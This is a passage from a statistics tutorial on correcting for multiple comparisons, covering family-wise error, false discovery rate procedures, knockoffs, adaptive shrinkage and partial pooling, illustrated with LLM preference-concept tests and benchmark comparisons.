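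The argument for a wide family is that every test is another chance of a false positive, however the tests are grouped. If five families are each corrected at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive in the demographic table can reach 25%. This matters because a reader who quotes the most surprising row is choosing from the whole table. Narrow families are also easy to abuse, since a researcher can avoid correction by treating each test as its own family.

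In *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 articles, of which five advised against adjustment, eleven recommended it only in certain cases and two favoured it generally. They propose that researchers should correct if they give some results more emphasis because of their small p-values. The family is then the set of tests whose results could have been emphasised in this way.

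One of their examples is structured much like the demographic table. A cancer study tests 23,081 markers of one molecular type and 825 of another for an association with survival. If the researchers will report the significant markers of both types whatever they find, they can correct within each type. If they will focus on whichever type gives the stronger results, they must correct over all 23,906. By this rule, Movva and colleagues can defend treating the five groupings as separate families, because they report all five. Someone who uses their table to claim that politics matters more than gender needs a single family that covers all five groupings.

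The rule also keeps irrelevant tests out. In another example, an animal experiment involves 96 possible tests, but only eight could produce a finding that the researchers would emphasise. The others concern a treatment already known to work, or patterns that would make them suspect a fault in the experiment. In a preference study, researchers usually wouldn't emphasise an effect of length or response order, such as judges preferring longer answers, so those coefficients don't belong in the family with thirty new concepts.

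Calling each test a separate question doesn't remove the need for correction. Hoffmann and colleagues imagine a company that tests three doses of a drug, finds a significant effect only for the third and says that it had three individual hypotheses. If the company then recommends the third dose, it has selected that result for its small p-value. A researcher who tests thirty concepts and advises developers about jokes because that concept was significant has done the same.

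The rule's proposers acknowledge its weaknesses. Emphasis is a matter of degree, researchers can persuade themselves that they always meant to focus on jokes, and readers may pick out the significant results even from a neutral report. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore suggest printing unadjusted and adjusted p-values side by side, which also lets readers correct for a different family.

Widening the family often raises the win rate needed for significance by only a few points. With 400 comparisons per concept, a concept needs a win rate of about 55% to be significant when tested alone, 58% as one of thirty tests, and 59% as one of 150 (thirty concepts and five judges). With Holm's rule, widening the family can even leave some thresholds unchanged. The *evalci* analysis corrects for all 36 pairs of models, although it reports only the eight gaps between neighbours. The other 28 pairs are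 so far apart that they pass first, so the three closest gaps have the same thresholds as they would in a family of eight.

### The argument against routine correction

Some researchers reject correction altogether. The best-known is the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), he argued that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for whatever researchers observe. He thought this contradicted the premise of empirical research that nature follows regular laws.

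Rothman's practical argument is that correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If jokes have a true win rate of 56%, a Bonferroni correction for thirty tests cuts the power of a test on 400 comparisons from 67% to about 23%. In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014), he calls it absurd to accept this tradeoff without estimating how common and how harmful each error is. He argues that correction would make sense if scientists studied random numbers, because every significant result would be false. But when they study biological relations they expect to exist, he thinks missed effects may be the greater danger.

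Preference data partly support him. In Community Alignment, 29 of 31 concepts have an association with the outcome that remains significant after Bonferroni correction, so chance is a poor first explanation there. Concepts describe how two responses differ, and judges base their choices on those differences, so it would be surprising if most concepts had exactly no association with the outcome.

The proof of Bonferroni works for any number m₀ of concepts without effect, so it doesn't require every null hypothesis to be true. This is Frane's reply to Rothman. If ten of thirty concepts have an effect, independent, uncorrected tests of the other twenty at the 5% level still produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. Even a researcher who doubts that any effect is exactly zero has reason to worry, because noise can make a tiny effect look substantial or reverse its apparent direction.

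Greenland and Hofman (2019) criticise both camps in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*. They accept informal judgement when a study has one focused question and a few closely related hypotheses, and reports all results in equal detail. They expect unadjusted results to be very misleading when a study searches through many weak possibilities. But they think Bonferroni suits only cases where real effects are very rare and false positives do far more harm than missed effects.

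They prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together. Such a model treats the concepts' true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the centre, with noisier estimates moving further. Suppose the true win rates of a set of concepts have a standard deviation of 4 points around 50%. Jokes, with an observed win rate of 56% and a standard error of 2.5 points, would get an estimate of about 54.3%. The method uses information from the other concepts without imposing a stricter threshold, but it relies on the concepts being comparable. The estimate for a rare concept with an unusually large effect, such as a refusal, may be pulled too far.

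A developer who plans to reverse the labels on a thousand training comparisons because of one concept has good reason to control the FWER, since a single false positive could corrupt the data. A researcher choosing twenty concepts for a follow-up experiment can tolerate one or two false positives, and may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the concepts chosen.

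## The false discovery rate and its procedures

The false discovery proportion is the number of false positives in a study divided by the number of significant results, or zero if nothing is significant. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the whole study, each with fresh comparisons.

The FDR is never higher than the family-wise error rate (FWER), because the proportion of significant results that are false is zero in a study without false positives and at most 1 in any other. If no concept has an effect, every significant result is false, so the proportion is either 0 or 1 and the two rates are equal. When real effects are common, the FDR can be much lower than the FWER. For example, a method that found the same 20 real effects and one false positive in every study would have an FWER of 100% and an FDR of 1/21, or 4.8%.

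Controlling the FDR at 5% is also different from using a p-value threshold of 0.05. In the earlier example of 1,000 concepts, 40% of the results significant at that threshold were false when 100 concepts had an effect, and 7% were false when 500 did. The threshold has to depend on the data to keep this share low in both cases.

The FDR also does not give the share of false findings in a particular list. If seven concepts are significant, that share can be 0%, 14%, 29% and so on, but not 5%. A method that put one false concept in every third list of seven, and none in the others, would meet a 5% target. If no concept has an effect, a method with an FDR of 5% returns an empty list 95% of the time and an entirely false list the other 5%.

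### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. For m tests and a target of α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with αk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that concept significant, along with every concept that has a smaller p-value, even one that missed its own threshold.

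The table applies the rule at 0.05 to the ten p-values from the Holm example. The Benjamini–Yekutieli columns show a stricter version, explained below.

| k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Adjusted p | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.0017 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.0034 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | 0.045 |
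| 4 | 0.0061 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.0068 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.0085 | 0.070 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.23 | 0.015 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.050 | 0.62 | 0.017 | 1 |

Seven concepts remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, compared with four under Holm and eight without correction. The adjusted p-value is the original p-value times m/k, or the smallest such product further down the list if that is lower. For example, the third concept's product is 0.017, but its adjusted p-value is 0.015 because the fourth concept's product is 0.015.

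In the example of 1,000 concepts, the threshold is about 0.0009 when 100 have an effect. The rule then finds about 17 of them, along with less than one false positive on average. When 500 have an effect, the threshold rises to about 0.011, and the rule finds about 220 of them, along with five false positives.

A short calculation shows why the rule works. If R concepts pass, the threshold is αR/m. Each of the m₀ concepts without an effect has a p-value below a fixed threshold t with probability t, so about m₀ × αR/m of them should pass. Dividing by R gives a false share of α × m₀/m, which is at most α. This argument is incomplete because it treats the threshold as fixed, when it actually depends on the same p-values.

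### What happens when the tests are related

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to keep the procedure's FDR at or below α × m₀/m. The first is that the p-values are independent. The second is a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that the other p-values never tend to be lower when the p-value for a concept without an effect is higher.

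Benjamini and Yekutieli's version works under any dependence because it runs the same rule with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Before this division, a concept without an effect has probability α/m of a p-value between the thresholds for k − 1 and k. A concept with a p-value in that range is significant only if at least k concepts are, so it adds at most 1/k to the false share. Summing over k, each concept without an effect adds at most (α/m)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) to the expected false share, however the tests are related.

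For ten tests the sum is 2.93, and Benjamini–Yekutieli keeps four of the ten concepts. The third p-value, 0.0052, is just above its threshold of 0.0051, but its concept is kept because the fourth p-value is below its own threshold. Holm keeps the same four concepts, also works under any dependence, and gives a stronger guarantee, so Benjamini–Yekutieli has no advantage here. It is useful only when the list of findings is longer. With thirty tests the sum is about 4, so the rule is stricter than Bonferroni unless at least four concepts pass.

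Tests of concepts from one dataset are rarely independent, and it is doubtful whether they meet the positive-dependence condition. Lei (2026) explains in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet it if the statistic for each concept without an effect is not negatively correlated with any other statistic. But researchers usually run two-sided tests, which can break the condition even when every correlation is positive. In a joint regression, the estimates for two overlapping concepts also tend to be negatively correlated.

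For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the rule controls the FDR for two-sided normal tests, however the tests are correlated. In July 2026 Dobriban published a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro had found in about 90 minutes. In it, the rule's FDR exceeds 1.04% at a target of 1% when the number of tests is large enough. Lei then showed that the rule can fail at every target. At a target of 5%, the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests.

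These constructions need an unlucky combination of conditions. In Dobriban's, 96% of the tests have no effect, and one random factor influences every test. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) traces all of the excess FDR to the 6% of datasets in which that factor is largest. In those datasets, the factor pushes the tests without an effect away from zero and the real effects towards zero. In preference data, the factor could be a batch of annotators with an unusual taste, but that taste would have to make irrelevant concepts look influential and also hide the real ones. Dobriban's simulations show a clear excess only with 20,000 tests, where the FDR is about 1.04%.

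A researcher testing thirty concepts therefore has no proof that Benjamini–Hochberg holds the FDR at 5%, but has little reason to expect correlation between concepts to push it far above that. A bigger danger is computing p-values as if judgements by the same annotator were independent, which neither version of the rule can correct.

Correlation affects the false share of an individual list much more than it affects the average. In Sun's simulation of 10,000 tests, 90% of them without an effect and with a target of 10%, the false share averaged about 9% whether the tests were independent or had a typical correlation of 0.1, but correlation raised its standard deviation from 1.1 percentage points to 5.2. When the noise came from real gene measurements, with stronger correlations, the false share averaged 8% overall, 27% in the 20% of datasets where it was highest, and 1.5% in the 20% where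 it was lowest.

Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that for two-sided normal tests with any correlations, the probability that at least a share x of a single Benjamini–Hochberg list is false is at most eα/x, where e ≈ 2.72. At a target of 5%, the chance that at least half the list is false is therefore at most 27%. Wei's corresponding limit on the FDR itself is 41%, but for thirty concepts Benjamini and Yekutieli's sum already gives a tighter limit of 20%.

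### Picking from the list and padding the family

Suppose a researcher tests ten new concepts, and only one has a p-value below 0.05, at 0.03. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure its threshold is 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005, so it fails. The researcher then adds 20 concepts with obvious effects, such as refusing a harmless request, and all 20 have tiny p-values. The concept at 0.03 is now 21st of 30, so its threshold rises to 0.05 × 21/30 = 0.035 and it passes, although the evidence about it hasn't changed. Under Holm's rule its threshold would be 0.005 with or without the additions.

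This trick doesn't violate the theorem, since one false positive in a list of 21 is only 4.8% of the list. The mistake is to apply the 5% to the new concept alone. Suppose 30 concepts are tested, none of the ten new ones has an effect, and the tests are independent. The FDR of the full list is then 0.05 × 10/30, or 1.7%. But the chance that at least one new concept passes is about 30%, and any that pass are false positives. The FDR among the new findings, the only ones worth reporting, is therefore also about 30%.

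A researcher can do this unintentionally, because length, refusals and formatting often go into the same analysis as the concepts under study, and each strong result loosens the threshold for the others. A reader can also cause the problem by quoting only the most surprising concepts from a long list. These are usually less plausible, so false positives are likely to be more common among them than in the full list.

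The simplest remedy is to run the rule on the new concepts alone, provided the researcher chose them before seeing the results. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) offers another, called Focused BH, for researchers who plan to filter their findings, for example to remove near-duplicates. At each possible threshold t, it divides mt, the maximum expected number of false positives, by the number of findings that survive the filter. It then uses the largest t for which this ratio is within the target.

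If a filter removes the 20 obvious concepts, a threshold of 0.03 gives 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 expected false positives and one surviving finding, a ratio of 90%. The new concept would need a p-value of 0.0017, which is stricter than the requirement for testing the other ten concepts alone, because all thirty tests are still included in the calculation. The researcher must also be able to apply the filter at every threshold, so a reader's later choice of the most quotable result cannot serve as the filter.

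### A hundred ladders and sixteen models

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg in a study of language models' preferences between described outcomes. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should normally also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times and reversing the order of the two options in half of the questions.

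For each ladder, they fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs, with the version's rung and the identity of the alternative as predictors, and measured how well it predicted the model's choices in the remaining 20%. They then shuffled the rungs 200 times and refitted the regression each time. The p-value was (b + 1)/201, where b is the number of refitted regressions that predicted at least as well as the original. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to the p-values of each model's 100 ladders.

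About 95% of the ladders passed. The rows of the results table add up to 1,519 of 1,597, while the printed total is 1,434 of 1,497. The difference exactly equals the results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, for which 85 of 100 ladders passed.

The correction did almost nothing because so many ladders passed. If 95 of 100 ladders pass, the threshold is about 0.0475, and correction changes a ladder's result only if exactly nine of the 200 shuffles matched the real order. The strong ladders loosened the threshold for the weak ones, just as the 20 obvious concepts did. No ladder could have passed under Bonferroni, because its threshold is 0.0005 and 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.005.

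The appendix of Ajayi and colleagues misstates the guarantee. It says that if the researchers declare k ladders significant, FDR control "guarantees that no more than ⌈0.05·k⌉" of them "are expected to be false discoveries", where the brackets mean rounding up. But the theorem limits the average share of false discoveries over all the lists the procedure could have produced, and lists of a particular length can have a much higher share. When no ladder has an effect, every nonempty list is 100% false. For k = 1, the rounding also makes the stated limit meaningless, because it allows the only discovery to be false. A correct version would be: "If the p-values and their dependence meet the procedure's conditions, the share of discoveries that are false averages at most 5% over repetitions of the study."

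The appendix also presents the procedure as a remedy for an inflated family-wise false positive rate, but the procedure doesn't control that rate when some effects are real. If 95 ladders had a clear effect and five had none, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in five. The researchers applied the procedure to all 100 ladders of a model together, so the 5% limit on the false discovery rate isn't guaranteed within a single category, such as the three ladders about personal freedom.

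Passing the test shows only a weak form of coherence. GLM-4.5 Base passed on 99 ladders, but its preference rose or held steady at every rung in only 10% of the ladder–alternative combinations. The regression can also fit a negative slope, so a model that reliably preferred the worse versions would pass too.

### Knockoffs

Benjamini–Hochberg needs a valid p-value for every concept. Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values, and they suit regressions that include many overlapping features at once. For each feature, the researcher generates a synthetic copy, the knockoff, without using the outcomes. The copies have to be so faithful that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. Then:

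1. Fit one model to the original features and the copies together.
2. For each feature, compute W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.
3. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most α.
4. Select the features with W ≥ t.

The null hypothesis, as in a joint regression, is that a feature adds nothing once the others are known. Such a feature is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of features that score at least t below their copies therefore estimates how many useless features score at least t above theirs.

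The added 1 makes the method unsuitable for short lists. The ratio can't meet a 5% target unless the method selects at least 20 features, or a 10% target unless it selects at least 10. Movva and colleagues tested 22 concepts on LMArena and found seven significant. Knockoffs with a 5% target would have had to select at least 20 of the 22, or none.

This is no obstacle with hundreds of features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, with the sentiment of film review sentences (positive or negative) as the outcome. From 32,768 features of the small language model Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar took the 512 most active over 4,096 sentences, without using the sentiment labels. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512.

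Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the originals. SAE features are far from normally distributed, since they are zero most of the time and, in this kind of SAE, never negative. One of the highest-ranked features is active in 5.2% of the sentences and has a mean of 0.16. A normal copy with the same mean and variance is nonzero in every sentence and negative in at least 40% of them.

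Such a copy is easy to tell from its original, so the swapping condition fails, and the proof that a useless feature is equally likely to win or lose no longer holds. The true FDR could be above or below 10%. The abstract mentions the normal "surrogate", but the introduction describes the approach as making "no assumptions about feature independence or normality". Like the conditional randomization test, knockoffs need an accurate model of the features but no model of the outcome. A researcher could check the feature model by swapping random features with their copies and testing whether a classifier can detect the swaps.

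FDR control limits false positives among the selected features, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the features "represent noise or spurious correlations". A real feature can be left out because its effect is small, it is rare, or another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar's way of building the copies can also exclude real features. All 512 copies differ from their originals by the same absolute amount, which can't exceed a limit set by the least variable combination of features. A highly variable feature therefore gets a copy that is almost a duplicate, and it can score below that copy even if it matters.

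The published figures don't fit pure noise very well either. Of the 383 unselected features, 203 beat their copies and at most 180 lost, a small surplus in the direction that real effects would produce. The reported fivefold gap in average W between selected and unselected features isn't evidence against pure noise, because the method selected features by W. Even with perfect copies, Enkhbayar's claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" would be wrong, because the 10% is again a limit on the average over studies, not on one list.

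*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) also applies knockoffs to pairwise comparisons, but to find annotators who favour the left or the right option regardless of content, rather than to study concepts. Its model explains each choice by the difference in quality between the two items plus a personal position bias, which is zero for most annotators. The knockoff copies imitate the variables that record who made each judgement. The researchers know those variables exactly, so unlike Enkhbayar they don't have to guess a distribution, but they rely on a linear model of the choices instead.

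In simulations with 150 annotators, 50 of them biased, the method found nearly all 50. The share of flagged annotators who were not biased averaged between 9.5% and 12.6%, slightly over the 10% target in most settings. In real data, the method flagged 17 of 94 people who judged which of two photographed faces was older, 6 of 346 who compared the difficulty of texts, and 36 of 340 who chose between universities.

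The method uses both how often annotators choose left or right and how often they agree with the overall ranking. In the text data, two annotators chose the left option in all six of their comparisons, but the method flagged only the one who agreed with the ranking three times, not the one who agreed five times. But one of the 36 people flagged in the university data had made only one comparison, which isn't enough to distinguish a biased annotator from a careful one. Xu and colleagues allow for a small percentage of false positives, so the percentage across the whole list may still be close to the target, but a platform that banned everyone on the list would ban that person because of a single comparison.

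## What correction costs in power and how to choose a method

Correction makes it harder for real effects to reach significance, so researchers who want to keep the same power have to collect more preference comparisons. The number they need depends on the significance threshold, the power they want and the smallest effect they want to detect.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose jokes have a true win rate of 56%, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 0.05 threshold. The observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff. Solving for the number of comparisons gives

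n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²,

where w is the true win rate. For w = 0.56, n is about 540. With a Bonferroni correction for thirty concepts, 1.96 becomes 3.14 and n rises to about 1,100.

Further tests add little to the number of comparisons required, because the tails of a bell curve thin out so quickly that a much stricter threshold is only slightly further from 50%. The same calculation gives about 1,290 comparisons for a hundred concepts and 1,660 for a thousand. The size of the effect matters much more. A win rate of 53% requires about 2,180 comparisons when tested alone and 4,400 as one of thirty.

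Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the number of comparisons needed per concept depends on the other concepts' effects. If ten of the thirty concepts have a true win rate of 56% and the rest have no effect, about 760 comparisons per concept give 80% power. If only jokes have an effect, the number needed is close to the 1,100 required under Bonferroni.

These figures assume independent comparisons. In the earlier example of 20 annotators with 20 judgements each, the design effect was 2.9, so dependence within annotators would reduce power more than correcting for thirty concepts does.

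### Why common concepts have the advantage

Only comparisons in which the concept distinguishes the two responses count towards n. If jokes distinguish the responses in 10% of pairs, the dataset needs about 5,400 comparisons for a single test and 11,000 for one of thirty tests. The required dataset size is roughly proportional to 1/(pd²), where p is the share of pairs that the concept separates and d is the distance of its win rate from 50%. If a concept is a tenth as common, its effect must therefore be about 3.2 times as large for a test on the same dataset to have the same power.

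On LMArena, refusing has a Δ win-rate of −31 points and separates 16% of pairs, while Markdown formatting has a Δ of +19 points and separates 45%. At the Bonferroni threshold for that dataset's 22 concepts, detecting either effect with 80% power would take about 950 comparisons in total. Detecting the effect of substantive answers about abortion, which have a Δ of +11 points and separate 4% of PRISM's pairs, would take about 31,000.

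In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons and thirty concepts, a concept with a 53% win rate in half of the pairs has an 86% chance of being significant, but one with a 65% win rate in 1% of the pairs has only about a 45% chance. Significance is therefore a poor guide to which concepts matter most where they occur. Dropping rare concepts before testing doesn't help the others much. Testing twenty concepts instead of thirty lowers the number of pairs needed to detect an effect of jokes only from 1,100 to about 1,030. Researchers who care about a rare concept can collect more comparisons on prompts that tend to produce it.

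### Forty comparisons on a leaderboard

The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether one language model is more accurate than another. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on four benchmarks multiplies the required sample by about 2.11. Without correction, 11 of the 40 comparisons have too few benchmark questions for 80% power to detect a gap of the observed size. Correction raises that number to 14. Both counts include all seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 percentage points.

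On another benchmark, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten are unresolved. Correcting for nine tests doesn't change that, but allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject raises the count to six. Kotawala also considers correcting for all 45 pairs, which multiplies the required sample by 2.14, and notes that the four unresolved pairs stay unresolved. But distinguishing the fifth- and sixth-ranked models takes 5,786 questions before this correction and would take about 12,400 after it, more than the benchmark has, so a fifth pair becomes unresolved.

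One of the 40 gaps is only 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. The benchmark would need about twice as many questions to detect a gap that small reliably. The same is true of any result that barely passes the threshold, because if the true effect equals the estimate, a repeat of the study has only about a 50% chance of significance. An estimate that was singled out for being significant is also probably too large, so researchers should instead plan a study around the smallest effect they would act on.

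### Adaptive shrinkage

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg use only p-values. Adaptive shrinkage, which Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, introduced for large studies such as those of gene activity, uses each effect's estimate and standard error. It assumes that the true effects come from a distribution with a single peak at zero, so small effects are more common than large ones. The procedure is:

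1. Represent this distribution as a mixture of a spike at exactly zero and many bell curves of different widths, all centred on zero.
2. Find the mixture that best explains all the estimates together, with a penalty that favours a large spike so that the method doesn't understate the false discovery rate.
3. Combine the mixture with each concept's own estimate and standard error to get a range of plausible values for its true effect.

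The result is an estimate closer to zero, an interval and a local false sign rate, which is the probability of being wrong about the effect's direction. In Stephens's example, an effect has a 95% probability of being negative, 3% of being zero and 2% of being positive, so calling it negative carries a 5% risk of error.

The standard error matters because equal p-values can come from very different data. Benjamini–Hochberg treats 62 wins out of 100 and 20,240 out of 40,000 alike, since both have a p-value of 0.016. Adaptive shrinkage pulls the 62% much further towards 50% because that estimate is much less precise.

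The method assumes that the estimates are independent. Overlapping concepts violate this assumption, which Stephens describes as hard to relax. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation* (2017) extends the method to data with unwanted variation, but the extension is not safe for every set of correlated concepts.

### Three corrections on paired-choice surveys

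Liu and Shiraito (2022), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Conjoint Analysis*, compared the three methods on surveys in which people choose between two profiles. They simulated a survey like the one about immigrants that Ham and colleagues reanalysed. Comparing every value of its nine attributes with a reference value takes 41 tests.

In one set of 1,000 simulated surveys, no attribute had an average effect, because half of the respondents liked what the other half disliked. Without correction, more than 90% of the surveys produced at least one significant result. Independent tests with a false positive rate of exactly 5% would produce at least one in 88% of surveys, so the individual tests may have been slightly too lenient. Under some other settings, around 80% of the uncorrected surveys had a false positive. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg each avoided false positives in more than 90%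 of the 1,000 surveys, and adaptive shrinkage avoided them in nearly all.

When only gender had an effect, every method detected it in every survey, so correction did not reduce power. The choice of method mattered when ten of the 41 effects were real. The table, based on the August 2022 draft, shows the share of surveys with each outcome. The two versions of adaptive shrinkage build the distribution of effects from different shapes.

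| Method | Found all ten effects | At least one false positive | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 98% | 74% | 26% |
| Bonferroni | 65% | 3% | 62% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 92% | 34% | 61% |
| Adaptive shrinkage (uniform) | 79% | 20% | 62% |
| Adaptive shrinkage (normal) | 77% | 16% | 65% |

All the corrections are exactly right about equally often and differ mainly in the kind of mistake they make. The 34% for Benjamini–Hochberg is consistent with its guarantee, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. One false finding alongside ten real ones is only 9% of the total.

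Liu and Shiraito also reanalysed two published surveys. In the immigrant survey, Americans appeared to prefer immigrants from India to those from Sudan, Somalia and Iraq. Benjamini–Hochberg and adaptive shrinkage largely preserved this result, while Bonferroni kept only the penalty for Iraq. Without correction, seven professions had a significant advantage over janitors. Benjamini–Hochberg kept all seven, Bonferroni dropped financial analysts and computer programmers, and adaptive shrinkage dropped construction workers.

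The other survey asked people in Vietnam which countries they would prefer as trading partners. The original study found a preference for military allies, which is hard to interpret because Vietnam has a policy of not forming military alliances. This result remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg but not under the other two methods.

Liu and Shiraito think adaptive shrinkage gives the most sensible conclusions in the immigrant survey, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the true effects. Their judgment is weak evidence for the method, because a researcher who picks a correction because its results look plausible is choosing among results after seeing them, which is one of the problems correction is supposed to solve.

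### Simulations from evalstats

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical tests for AI evaluations. To set its defaults, Arawjo simulated 3 to 20 systems, all scored on the same set of 15 to 1,000 items, and tested every pair of systems. Power here is the chance of finding the best system significantly different from every other one. The table shows averages over all the simulated sizes.

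| Method | FWER, pass/fail scores | Power | FWER, continuous scores | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by accounting for combinations of true null hypotheses that are logically impossible. For example, if systems A and B are equal and B and C are equal, then A and C must be equal too. Tests of separate concepts have no such logical links, so the procedure would give the same results as Holm's. Romano–Wolf, like Westfall–Young, uses the correlation between tests.

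Arawjo checks false positives in simulations where the systems do not differ. Benjamini–Hochberg also controls the FWER in that case, so it seems to have the most power without producing more false positives. It may not control the FWER when some effects are real, as Liu and Shiraito's 34% figure shows. Arawjo includes Benjamini–Hochberg only for reference, and recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer.

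The methods that control the FWER differ in power by at most about two percentage points, so more data would help far more than a more sophisticated correction. Romano–Wolf can also produce too many false positives when pass/fail data are very lopsided. Arawjo advises against it if any group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, which could easily happen with rare concepts.

### Partial pooling instead of correction

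Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that researchers should build a hierarchical model of all the effects instead of correcting the p-values. They doubt that effects in social science are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's sign wrong or greatly misjudging its size. Bonferroni correction widens the intervals without changing the estimates, while a hierarchical model pulls the estimates toward each other (partial pooling).

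If the true win rates follow a bell curve centred on 50% with standard deviation τ, and a concept's observed win rate is z standard errors (SE) from 50%, partial pooling changes z to

z / √(1 + SE²/τ²).

With the 4-point standard deviation assumed earlier, the adjusted z for jokes is 2.0 instead of 2.4, and the 95% interval runs from about 50.2% to 58.5%. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the adjusted z is 1.5 and the interval includes 50%. The number of concepts doesn't appear in the formula, so testing more of them affects the result only by changing the estimate of how widely true effects vary.

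Gelman and colleagues tested the approach in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects varied little compared with the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found a significant difference in only 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. When they doubled the spread of the true effects, the model found more differences, and 96% of them had the right sign.

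They also compared average mathematics scores across American states, where real differences are large. The hierarchical model found more differences than a false discovery rate correction did. Part of that gain may come from a looser cutoff. They counted a difference as clear if one state scored higher in 95% of the model's simulations, which corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.10.

The hierarchical approach assumes that nobody has a reason to expect one effect to be larger than another before seeing the data. If there is a reason, as with refusals, the model can include it, for example by giving safety concepts their own average. Gelman and colleagues admit, however, that complicated structures are harder to model. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) still describes the problem of multiple Bayesian comparisons as unclear and presents the hierarchical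 solution as a suggestion.

Gelman and colleagues also accept that correction can be reasonable when true effects are close to zero. Their example is a study reporting that very attractive parents had more daughters (p = 0.015). They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0025 and the result would not be significant. A Bayesian analysis that accounted for how small known differences in sex ratios are gave only a 58% probability that the effect was positive.

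### Choosing by purpose

Liu and Shiraito recommend Bonferroni for confirming earlier findings, Benjamini–Hochberg for exploration and adaptive shrinkage for cases in between. But they also suggest Benjamini–Hochberg when previous studies strongly indicate an effect, which is often true in confirmatory studies. The choice is better based on how the result will be used and how much harm a false positive or a missed effect would do.

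If a screen for concepts to study further misses one, that concept may never be tested again. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% or 10% and a ranking from a hierarchical model are both suitable for such a screen. The follow-up needs new comparisons, but it can use a milder correction. If five concepts go forward, a Bonferroni correction for five tests requires about 810 informative comparisons to detect a 56% win rate, instead of 1,100 for thirty tests.

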